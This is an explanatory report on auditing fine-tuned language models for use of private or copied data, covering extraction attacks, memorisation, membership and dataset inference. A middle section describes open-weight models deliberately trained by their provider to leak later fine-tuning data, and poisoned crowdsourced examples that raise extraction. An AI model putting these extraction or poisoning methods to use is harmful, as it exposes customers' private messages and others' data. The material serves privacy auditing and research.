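In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and sent it 10,000 of its own training instructions. None of its responses exactly matched the original. Yet when they supplied the correct response up to a given point, the model predicted the next token correctly about 83% of the time. It had learned most of the wording but made enough errors to diverge from the original. If the training reply begins "Thanks for getting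 in touch" and the model begins "I'm sorry to hear that", the rest is likely to differ too.

Differentiated Data Extraction generates alternatives to the fine-tuned model's most likely reply. It records the probability of each token in that reply. Wherever a probability is below 0.8, it substitutes the second most likely token and lets the model continue, for up to ten alternatives. The base model continues from the same points. The method then keeps two of the fine-tuned model's replies. One is the reply most similar to the base model's replies, in case the fine-tuned model has only partly learned the example. The other is the reply least similar to the fine-tuned model's other replies, in case it has learned the example thoroughly.

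The gains are modest. Li and colleagues measured overlap with the original wording by BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared words and short phrases. Given the full instruction, their method scored 0.676 on code and 0.445 on mathematics, compared with 0.651 and 0.390 for the same number of ordinary samples. Across all settings, the average relative improvement was 9.96% over ordinary sampling and 5.73% over an older extraction method. The method did worse at recovering the question from the answer, with scores of 0.433 and 0.227, because many questions can have the same answer.

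An auditor would also struggle to choose between the two replies. When the question was known, the reply closer to the base model was the better match in only 54% of cases.

The method doesn't depend much on having the right base model. In a small test on mathematics, it scored 0.465 with the true base and 0.463 and 0.455 with two unrelated models, against 0.387 for ordinary sampling. This helps if the developer has retired the base, but it also suggests the contrast with the base contributes less than one might expect.

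The auditor needs token probabilities and a way to restart a reply partway through. Li and colleagues surveyed 14 model providers and found that all but one offered token probabilities or planned to. The largest companies have since moved away from offering them.

### How often a record has to appear

Whether anyone could recover a customer's details depends greatly on how many times they appear in the fine-tuning data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models. Each appeared between one and 50 times, and training made three passes over the data. They then gave each model the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the model's most likely continuation contained the right one.

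| Copies in the data | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

The planted details differed between rows, so some rows might have contained details that were easier to extract. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 details at each frequency. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten. Drawing ten random samples for each detail, instead of taking the most likely continuation, made little difference to the main results.

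The low rate in the first row, for details that appear in only one record, depends on the training settings. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues used whichever settings made each model best at its tasks. Gemma-3-1B then revealed 30% of these details, although the rate varied widely between runs. Llama-3.2-1B still revealed only 0.3%.

These rates probably overstate how much an auditor could extract, because the experimenters prompted the models with the exact instruction and preceding text used in training, and an auditor would have to guess both. But the models were small and the contractor's may be larger, and larger models generally memorise more.

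If the customer's dispute appears in only one transcript, the auditor will probably fail to extract it even if the contractor used that transcript. Membership inference is a better way to look for the dispute. The customer's email address is more likely to be extracted if it appears in the signature of every message she sent.

### Models prepared to leak

Some models leak much more because someone trained them to. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that the provider of an open-weight model can train it, before release, to reveal data that other people later use to fine-tune it. The provider then needs only black-box access to the fine-tuned model. In practical settings, the attack perfectly recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew the queries' opening words. The provider's training did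 little or no harm to the models' general performance, so ordinary benchmarks would not reveal it. None of the defences tested worked well without making the model considerably less useful.

The retailer's auditor can't use this method unless she released the base model. But the retailer should care which base model its contractor picks, since whoever released it might be able to read the retailer's customers' messages. The attack relies on training that covers the users' messages as well as the replies, which is the default in several open-source tools. The retailer could ask the contractor to train only on the replies, though Barbero and colleagues' results suggest that some messages might still leak.

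People who supply part of the fine-tuning data can also make the rest easier to extract. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that as few as 50 planted examples could substantially increase extraction. Auditors have also used extraction to recover the hidden phrases that trigger a planted behaviour.

### Recall or invention?

Suppose the contractor's model writes a complaint about a walnut sideboard that arrived with a cracked door. A real customer may have sent that message, or the model may have made it up after training on thousands like it. The auditor can't tell from the text alone, however specific it sounds. The retailer can check its own order records. If the complaint includes a real order number for that sideboard, the model is unlikely to have guessed it. If the complaint came from another company's customer, the retailer couldn't check it.

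Even an exact match with a real document can be a coincidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of comparable passages outside that data. By this estimate, about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives.

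Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. This threshold seems to work well for ordinary prose, since held-out documents in *FictionalQA* produced almost no matches. It matters most when the training data is secret. As *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) points out, anyone who claims to have extracted a text is also claiming that it was in the training data, so the match must be long and close enough to make memorisation by far the best explanation.

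Even a long match can be a false positive if the text is predictable. Li and colleagues tried two older attacks that don't target any particular example, and counted matches of 25 tokens. The more successful attack matched 3.22% of the time, but over three-quarters of its matches were strings like "(a) 15 (b) 16 (c) 17". When they read the matches, they found no real extractions. A help page may similarly contain a standard returns policy that hundreds of shops use. A match can also be misleading if the prompt contains the text, since a chatbot asked to repeat a page will do so whether or not it was trained on that page.

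Cooper and colleagues propose to measure predictability instead of assuming it away. The auditor scores the suspected page by how readily the model produces it, then scores N similar pages that can't have been in the training data, using the same kind of prompt. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of control pages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the competitor has 199 pages that it wrote but never published, and only one scores as high as the suspected page, then p is 2/200, or 1%. With 19 control pages, p could not fall below 5%, even if the suspected page outscored them all. The unpublished pages must again resemble the published ones, and testing many pages will still produce some false alarms.

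A page that fails the test may still have been in the data, and sampling will miss much of what a model has memorised. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 70B on books, probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage were enough to indicate memorisation, because the corresponding passages from an unseen book were even less probable. Such a passage is too improbable to find by sampling, but an auditor with token probabilities and a copy of the book could identify it.

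### Text that came from pretraining

A page that the model has memorised didn't necessarily come from the contractor, because the base model may have memorised it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make text that the base model memorised easier to extract, even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain that text.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. In one experiment, all the training passages came from Haruki Murakami's novels. Given summaries of books by other authors, the models then reproduced parts of those books word for word. The longest unbroken passage across the experiments exceeded 460 words. Since the books weren't in the fine-tuning data, the models must have memorised them before fine-tuning.

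Liu and colleagues claim that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure is invalid. It counts every word in any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage, and the summaries in the prompts already contain names, events and some of the phrasing. Cooper also points out that Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how much of the score comes from chance and from the prompts.

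The paper now includes a breakdown that partly supports Cooper. In the experiments across authors, 76.6% of the counted words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. But the figures vary greatly between books. For GPT-4o and *Coraline*, matches of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of the whole book. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal earlier memorisation. The auditor needs only those two points, since whether a memorised book counts as a legal copy is a separate dispute.

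Liu and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-405B shows how easily an auditor could blame the wrong company. Meta released both the original pre-trained model and the chat version. By the same measure, coverage was 92% in the pre-trained model and between 10.5% and 24.5% in the chat version, then rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after the chat version was fine-tuned on Murakami. The measure exaggerates all of these figures, but the pattern is clear. An auditor who compared the fine-tuned model only with the chat version would conclude that the contractor had added the books. She also needs to test the pre-trained model, which is possible only if its developer has released it.

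Even that may not be enough, because the original model may have memorised a page without reproducing it for her prompts. A better control is to fine-tune the same base on data that resembles the contractor's but definitely doesn't contain the competitor's pages, such as another shop's support transcripts. If this control model also writes out the pages, finding them in the contractor's model is no evidence against the contractor. The resemblance matters. In Liu and colleagues' tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels led models to reproduce about as much text as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while machine-written stories led to much less. But Cooper notes that even with those stories, two of the three models produced unbroken matches of 64 and 90 words.

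*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning changes to two matched models, only one of which had previously been trained on certain private details. Recovery of those details rose from 42% to 63% in that model but didn't rise in the other, which served as a control. The fine-tuning had therefore made memorized details easier to extract, rather than making the model better at guessing them.

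The customer's dispute is simpler because private support messages are unlikely to have been in the base model's pretraining data. For the competitor's complaint, the auditor should start with help pages published after that data was collected. The base model can't have memorised those pages, so a long and distinctive match would be evidence that the contractor fine-tuned on them.

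## Testing whether a given record was in the data

Even if the auditor can't extract the customer's dispute from the model, the customer can show her the text. The auditor can then use membership inference, which means checking the probabilities the model gives to those words for signs that it was trained on them.

### From raw loss to reference models

The simplest test uses the model's *loss* on the record, L(x), which is the average of −log p(token | everything before it) over the record's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the auditor calls the record a member if

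L(x) < γ

where γ is a threshold she chooses. An interface that reports probabilities only for the model's own replies isn't enough for this, because she has to score text that she supplies. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, point out that vLLM can return the numbers she needs, if whoever runs the server allows it.

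Raw loss is a poor test of membership because it mostly measures how predictable the text is. "Thank you for your patience while we look into this" has a low loss in any customer-service model, whether or not that exact transcript was in the data. An angry message full of misspellings has a high loss even if the contractor trained on it. At a false positive rate of 1%, Chen and colleagues typically identified about 2% of members using raw loss, compared with the 1% they would have identified by guessing.

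One remedy is to compare the record with slightly altered copies of itself. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) uses the loss on such copies to estimate what the record's loss would be if the model had never seen it. An auditor who has the base model can instead subtract the fine-tuned model's loss from the base model's:

score = L_base(x) − L_ft(x)

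The stock phrase now scores low, because both models assign it a high probability. But this correction doesn't always help. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tested it on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on news. At a false positive rate of 1%, the correction raised the true positive rate from 5.5% to 14.7% on one dataset but left it at 2.0% on another.

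Part of the problem is that the base model hasn't been trained on furniture complaints. Fine-tuning makes all such complaints more probable, including ones the contractor never had. To tell whether a model has learned the record or only the subject, the auditor needs reference models that were all trained on furniture complaints, some with the record and some without it.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and others published in 2022, works this way:

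1. The auditor collects a pool of transcripts like the contractor's, including every record she wants to test.
2. She fine-tunes many reference models from the same base, each on a random half of the pool. Every record is then in the training data of about half the models, so one set of models serves for all the records.
3. For each record, she computes the loss in every reference model and fits one bell curve to the losses from models trained on the record (IN) and another to the rest (OUT).
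4. She computes the record's loss in the contractor's model and compares the heights of the two curves at that value:

Λ(x) = p_IN(L(x)) / p_OUT(L(x))

Suppose the customer's dispute has an average loss of 2.0 in the reference models trained on it and 2.6 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If its loss in the contractor's model is 2.1, Λ is about 20, so that loss is about 20 times as likely if the contractor used the dispute as if he didn't. A loss of 2.3 would be equally likely either way. Another version of the test takes less computation because it uses only models trained without the record. It estimates how often they would produce a loss of 2.1 or lower, which in this example is about 0.6% of the time.

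The retailer has plenty of transcripts for the pool, but the auditor also needs a base model she can fine-tune and enough computing power to do it many times.

### What LiRA can do in pretraining

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigates why membership tests so often fail on pretrained language models. One possible reason was that the tests were too weak, because almost nobody can afford to pretrain the reference models that stronger tests need. To check this, Hayes and colleagues pretrained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models on web text, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack.

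LiRA beat guessing, but not by much. When models were trained for one pass over the usual amount of text for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. An outsider would do worse, since Hayes and colleagues knew the target's design and training recipe and drew their reference data from the same pool as the target's.

Training on the same data repeatedly made it easier to detect. The AUC was 0.620 for a model trained once on its full dataset and 0.744 for one trained twice on half of it, so that both saw the same amount of text. In another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. This is encouraging for auditors of fine-tuned models, which often train on the same data several times. However, the true positive rate at very low false positive rates didn't rise with the AUC and sometimes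 fell, so the extra passes may not help an auditor who needs to be nearly certain.

Hayes and colleagues also found that, of the 1,000 records LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were members. Guessing would have found about 500. To test whether the 713 could be extracted, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and measured how probable the next 50 were. Even the easiest record would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between how detectable a record was and how extractable it was.

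The auditor's failure to extract the dispute is therefore little evidence that the contractor didn't use it. If a membership test indicates that the dispute was in the training data, the retailer still can't conclude that the model would ever repeat it to another customer. This model had seen each record only once, so fine-tuned models may behave differently.

Adding reference models helps less after the first few dozen. Going from one to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, going from eight to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, and doubling from 128 to 256 added 0.2%. With four to 16 reference models, a related method called RMIA generally did at least as well as LiRA. RMIA compares the record with other texts from the same population as well as across models.

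### Tests for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models memorise more than pretrained ones, and three recent tests try to exploit this without training reference models. All three need token probabilities for text the auditor supplies, and two also need the base model.

Chen and colleagues first compared a fine-tuned model's loss with its base model's on about 10 million tokens, half of them from members. The largest improvements were useless for identifying members, because they came from specialist words that appear throughout the dataset, among both members and non-members. These improvements are so large that a few can dominate the average.

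Chen and colleagues' test subtracts the fine-tuned model's loss from the base model's at each token, then slides a short window along the text and records the share of windows in which the differences add up to more than zero. The final score averages this share over several window sizes. This limits the effect of any single token, which can distort a plain average of the differences. For example, in a ten-token message that was not in the training data, the difference might be 8 at "sideboard", in the middle of the message, and −0.2 at every other token. In a ten-token message that was in the data, it might be 0.3 at every token. The averages are 0.62 and 0.3, so the non-member looks more suspicious. With windows of three tokens, however, only three of the non-member's eight windows have a positive total, compared with all eight of the member's.

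Averaged over eleven datasets, the test had an AUC of 0.839 and detected 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The best of thirteen older methods had an AUC of 0.754 and detected 5.2%.

Ilić and colleagues also exclude tokens that the model predicts easily. Their test, EZ-MIA, uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most likely next token is wrong. Training pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is therefore tiny when p is 0.95 and close to its maximum when p is 0.02. The model may still get the token wrong after fine-tuning, but the correct token will have become more probable than it was in the base model.

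At each of these errors, the auditor takes the change in the correct token's log probability from the base to the fine-tuned model. She adds up the increases (P) and the decreases (N), and the score is

EZ = P / N

If the changes are +1.2, +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the score is 1.7/0.5, or 3.4. She has to run the record through each model only once. On GPT-2 models fine-tuned for three epochs, the test caught 39.4%, 66.3% and 82.6% of members on three datasets at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues', because the models and most of the data were different.

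EZ-MIA is less reliable for unusually short or long texts. In one experiment, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. Many customer messages are short, so the auditor should measure false positives separately for messages about as long as the customer's.

The third test doesn't need the base model. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, rely on diminishing returns. They fine-tuned a Llama model on medical questions and answers, then trained it a little longer on a mixture of examples it had seen and examples it hadn't. The loss fell by an average of 0.368 on the new examples and by only 0.125 on the old ones. An auditor can't train the contractor's model further, but she can get a similar effect by putting a hint, C, in front of the record:

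score = the lowest value, over several hints, of log p(reply | message) − log p(reply | C, message)

A score near zero means even the best hint hardly helped, presumably because the model had already learned the reply. The hint can be a similar example from a public dataset, the same message with a reply written by another model, or a copy of the record with some words blanked out. Blanking out roughly 30% to 70% of the reply worked best. Blanking out less revealed the answer for both members and non-members, and blanking out much more made the hint useless for both.

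On a fully fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the test using hints made from the record itself identified 51.8% of members in a set of news articles at a false positive rate of 1%. It identified 17.2% of members in the medical questions, which are probably more like support transcripts. The test depends on the model's ability to use context. On Pythia, which is weaker at this, it identified 14.4% of members in the news articles, compared with 53.1% for an older method that trains a reference model.

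### How the contractor fine-tuned the model

The fine-tuning technique can matter more than the choice of test. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular technique that needs fewer computing resources, leaves those weights unchanged and trains small added matrices called adapters. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models both ways on the same news articles. The table gives the share of members that EZ-MIA identified at two false positive rates.

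| Model | Full, at 1% | LoRA, at 1% | Full, at 0.1% | LoRA, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

For the smallest model with LoRA, the test was barely better than guessing. But on a different news dataset, the same test caught 46.7% of members in a Llama-2 model tuned with LoRA. Ilić and colleagues tried only one adapter size. Lu and colleagues tried two, and their best method caught 9.2% of members with the larger adapter, compared with 5.8% with the smaller one. When they combined LoRA with differential privacy, which adds noise during training, every test performed close to guessing.

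The auditor should therefore ask the contractor how he tuned the model before interpreting a negative result. A good test would probably have detected the dispute if he used full fine-tuning on a large model for several epochs, but it could easily have missed it if he used LoRA.

### Text-only access

The retailer has only a chat window, but *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes several tests that need just the model's text. One of them, PETAL, measures how close in meaning the model's tokens are to the record's, and uses that similarity to estimate the token probabilities that the chat window doesn't show. The auditor first uses another model, whose probabilities she can see, to learn how similarity relates to probability.

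Lu and colleagues adapted their own test to use similarity in the same way. On the fully fine-tuned Llama model, the adapted test had an AUC of 0.935 for news articles, 0.914 for medical questions and 0.781 for medical instructions. PETAL's AUCs were 0.902, 0.735 and 0.776.

These results are strong for text-only access, but Lu and colleagues don't report this version's true positive rates at 1% false positives or its performance on models tuned with LoRA. On the medical questions, the version that used probabilities had an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 17.2% of members at 1% false positives, and the text-only version would probably catch fewer.

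The customer may care more about whether the contractor used any data about her than whether it used one particular message. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* notes that existing text-only methods test single samples, and proposes testing whether the training data included information about a person or other entity instead.

### How many of the flags are right?

Suppose again that the contractor used 100 of the retailer's 10,000 old transcripts, and that the auditor tests all of them at a false positive rate of 1%. She will wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 he didn't use. If her test catches 14.6% of members, as Chen and colleagues' did on average, she will also flag about 15 of the 100 he did use. Only about 13% of her flags will be right. In general, if a share π of the candidates are members,

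share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Even with the 99.0% that EZ-MIA caught in the fully fine-tuned Llama-2, half the flags would be wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about 98 correct flags and 10 false alarms, so about 91% would be right. If the contractor had used LoRA, the same strict threshold would yield about four correct flags and 10 false alarms.

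The customer's case differs from that of a randomly picked record because she complained after recognising her own dispute in a reply to someone else. Suppose this alone makes it 50% likely that the contractor used her transcript. A flag from a test that catches 17.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1% would then raise the probability to about 95%. For a transcript picked at random from the 10,000, the same flag would raise it only from 1% to 15%. But the test would miss the customer's record more than four times in five even if the contractor had used it, so a negative result would be only weak evidence that he hadn't.

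All this assumes that the auditor knows her false positive rate. Researchers often set the threshold using records known to be in or out of the target model's training data, but she doesn't know which records are which. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) set it using reference models instead, as an outsider would have to. They used 256 models at a time, trained on images or shopping records, and aimed for one false positive in 100,000.

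LiRA's flags remained fairly reliable when the target had badly overfitted its training data. When the target was trained with standard techniques to reduce overfitting, the threshold carried over poorly from one model to another. On one set of images, the actual false positive rate averaged 33 in 100,000 and varied enormously. On average, 91% of flags were correct if 10% of the candidates were members, and 67% if 1% were. Repeating the whole procedure with new random choices also changed the flagged records considerably, although the ranking of records by score was more stable.

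These weren't language models, so the numbers may not carry over. The auditor would still be wise to repeat the test with new reference models and check whether the customer's dispute still ranks near the top.

She also needs non-members to check her false positive rate. The contractor can't have trained on messages that customers sent after he delivered the model, but those messages may mention new products or a recent postal strike. Her test could then distinguish old messages from new ones instead of members from non-members. Hayes and colleagues warn that this flaw undermines earlier studies reporting AUCs of around 0.8 on pretrained models. Lu and colleagues checked for it with a classifier that used only the words in each record, without access to the model. Its AUC was close to 0.5, as it should be. If a classifier like that can separate the auditor's two groups, she should find better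 non-members.

### Near-duplicates

Even a well-calibrated test may detect a near-copy of a record rather than the record itself. A customer may send the same complaint twice with small changes, and a reply may quote most of it. If the contractor trained on one of these texts and the auditor tests another, the test may well come out positive.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how often LiRA, a membership inference attack, flags an article as a member when only its near-duplicates were in the training data. They collected 200 news articles that had near-duplicates, such as syndicated copies with small edits, and fine-tuned a Pythia model many times on different combinations of the article and its near-duplicates. They calibrated LiRA in the usual way, to a 1% false positive rate on reference models that had seen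 neither the article nor anything like it. When the training data contained only the near-duplicates, LiRA flagged 99.7% of the absent articles as members.

Articles without near-duplicates caused no such problem. EZ-MIA also failed, flagging 63% of the absent articles at a setting meant to give a 5% false positive rate. With paraphrases that shared few words with the article, it flagged 10% at the same setting, so shared wording is the main cause.

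Even a small share of near-duplicates can ruin an audit. If 5% of the 9,900 unused transcripts had a near-duplicate in the contractor's data, the number of false alarms would rise from 99 to about 590 at the rates Liu and colleagues found for LiRA.

Near-duplicates can remain in the training data even if the contractor removed duplicates before training, because deduplication software removes only texts above some level of similarity. Liu and colleagues ran such software, retrained the model and tested the articles whose near-duplicates had survived. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the test still classified over 90% of these articles as members.

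For the language models, the auditor can in principle get around this problem by putting the near-duplicates in the training data of all her reference models and the exact record in only half of them. In an experiment with GPT-2 and Wikipedia passages, this separated members from non-members almost perfectly, because the exact wording left a trace of its own. But the auditor has to know which near-duplicates the contractor had, and usually only the contractor knows that.

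Otherwise she can make a weaker claim. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) counts a text as a member if the training data contained anything within a chosen distance of it. A distance of zero gives the usual definition. The weaker claim may be enough for the customer, since a lightly edited copy of her dispute contains the same private details. It is less useful for testing the suspected copying of help pages, because the contractor could have got nearly identical wording from another shop. The competitor also has many pages, so the auditor can pool the evidence from all of them.

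Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor presents a list of records that a company supposedly trained on. To discredit the auditor's test, the company asks the judge to run it on new, closely similar records that the company can't have used. In experiments with image models, the false positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the dataset as a whole. Rezaei and Liu conclude that a membership test can guide an investigation but shouldn't serve as proof on its own.

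The retailer's auditor can first test her own evidence by having someone write 50 new complaints about the same kind of delivery, some of them borrowing the customer's phrases, and scoring them alongside the real one. If the new ones score just as high, she can't claim that the contractor used that particular message.

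## Testing whether a whole dataset was used

The competitor has a thousand help pages. Dataset inference pools the evidence from all of them to decide whether the contractor used the collection, so the competitor doesn't have to prove that he used any particular page.

### Why pooling helps

Suppose that training on a page raises its membership score by 0.18 on average, while scores vary between pages with a standard deviation of 1. For a single page that is nearly useless, with an AUC of about 0.55. But the auditor can average the scores of n published pages, do the same for n comparable pages the contractor can't have had, and subtract. High and low scores largely cancel out in an average, so the standard deviation of the result is only √(2/n), while the expected difference is still 0.18. In standard deviations, that difference comes to

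z = 0.18 × √(n/2)

With 1,000 pages in each group, z is about 4, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in 100,000. The table gives the p-value she can expect for groups of different sizes. The last column shows the p-value if the contractor used only half the suspected pages, which halves the average increase.

| Pages in each group | He used all the suspected pages | He used half of them |
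|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.02 |

If he used half the pages, she needs four times as many pages for the same z. She should therefore test the pages most likely to have interested him, such as those on deliveries and returns, rather than everything the competitor published.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of pooling on OLMo 2 1B. They repeated a late stage of its training, covering 50 billion tokens, and swapped in some documents of their own. They had matched their documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then chosen one from each pair at random to include in the training data. Their reference model came from the developers' original run, which used the same data apart from the swapped documents.

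For documents the model had seen once, the AUC was 0.767, and the test identified only 3.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Averaging the scores of ten documents raised the AUC to 0.949, and averaging 20 raised it to 0.990. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

No outsider would have such a good reference model. A model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good, and the test needed 14 pairs with it. With the model from before this stage, which corresponds to the retailer's base model, the test needed 87. An auditor who has only the base model can still succeed, but she needs much more text.

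She can't tell from a significant result which pages the contractor used. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to select a list of likely members while limiting the expected share of mistakes, using confirmed non-members for calibration. But a method can meet that limit by selecting nothing. When Banaei and colleagues tried a similar procedure with a 5% limit, it identified no documents using their main score, even when half the candidates were members.

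Pooling also magnifies differences unrelated to membership. In the same experiment, training on scientific papers raised the average log probability per token of papers the model had never seen by 0.042, while training on a particular paper added only a further 0.023. Pooling more papers would not remove this general shift. If the auditor compared help pages with some other kind of text, she could get a tiny p-value against a contractor who had trained on somebody else's help pages.

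### The dataset inference procedure

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted dataset inference, which already existed for other kinds of models, to language models. They imagine a dispute in which a neutral arbiter, with grey-box access to the model, tests the claim of someone who suspects a developer of using their work. In the retailer's case, it would go like this:

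1. The competitor supplies a *suspect set* of published help pages and a *held-out set* of pages that it has kept private. Both must come from the same distribution, meaning that nothing systematic distinguishes them except that the contractor could have obtained the first set. The arbiter splits each set into two parts, A and B.
2. She runs the A parts through the model and computes 52 membership scores for each text. Some use the loss on the whole text or on its least probable tokens. Others compare the loss with how well the text compresses, with the loss on altered copies, or with another model's loss.
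3. She labels the suspect texts 0 and the held-out texts 1, and fits a linear regression that predicts the label from the scores. This gives each score a weight.
4. She applies those weights to the B parts, so that each text gets a single number, and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the held-out ones.

The t-test is essentially the calculation above, with the standard deviation estimated from the data. The regression is needed because no single score worked on every kind of text. For example, one score that did well on philosophy papers did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. The arbiter has to test on fresh texts because a regression on 52 scores will always find some combination that separates the A parts, if only by luck, and a lucky combination shouldn't work on the B parts.

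Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, a public dataset that comes with held-out texts. With 1,000 texts each from the training and held-out sets, the procedure detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile, often with p-values around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. For more than half the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When they compared two groups of held-out texts, they got no false positives.

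These results were impressive at the time, but the false-positive check was easy to pass. Both groups of texts came from the same held-out collection, so they matched about as closely as two sets of texts can. Maini and colleagues also counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, a threshold at which even a perfectly calibrated test would flag one innocent contractor in ten.

### The argument that it can't prove training

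Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no test of this kind can give convincing evidence against the developer of a large commercial model. An auditor of a fine-tuned model can dispute some steps of their argument.

It starts from the requirement that evidence must have a known, low false positive rate. That rate depends on how models trained without the data behave. To measure it, the accuser would have to train many such models, keeping everything else the same. This is impossible for a model like ChatGPT, because outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and couldn't afford the computation.

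Accusers therefore measure how often the test flags other texts that they know the developer didn't use, which is not the same as the false positive rate for the text in question. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain page would give it a low loss, but none would give a low loss to any of the comparison pages. A test that flags low losses would appear to have a false positive rate of zero, but its rate for that page would be 50%.

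The comparison texts also have to resemble the suspected ones, and texts written after the developer collected the training data often don't. Maini and colleagues had demonstrated this problem themselves by comparing articles from after 2023 with older Wikipedia passages that Pythia had never trained on. A popular membership score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.7, as if the older passages had been training data.

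An accuser could use only texts from just before and just after the cut-off date. But the developer may have downloaded that website a year earlier, so the suspected texts are not in the training data and the test can't detect them. Announced cut-off dates aren't always accurate either.

The remaining option is unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues had suggested, but drafts tend to be less polished than the final version. Zhang and colleagues' more original objection is that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the training data still contains reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles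 about Harry Potter. Comparing the published book with the alternative version would therefore lead to a false accusation that the developer trained on the book.

Something similar could easily happen with help pages. If other shops had copied the competitor's explanation of how to return a sofa, a model that a contractor trained on those shops' pages would assign higher probability to the published explanation than to the competitor's unpublished drafts. Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments with near-duplicates that a positive score on its own can't prove an individual copyright or licensing claim.

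Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence, including long verbatim extractions and random marks that the owner hid in the data before publishing it.

### What changes with fine-tuning

The argument is about models that nobody else can afford to retrain. Zhang and colleagues say that membership inference is sound when researchers can train the model with and without the data. A fine-tuned model comes much closer to meeting that condition.

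The retailer also knows which data the contractor was supposed to use, so the auditor could fine-tune 19 models from the same base on the retailer's transcripts alone and compute the average score of the competitor's pages in each. If the average is higher in the contractor's model than in all 19, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. This test compares models on the same pages, so she doesn't need unpublished pages, which might differ from the published ones in other ways.

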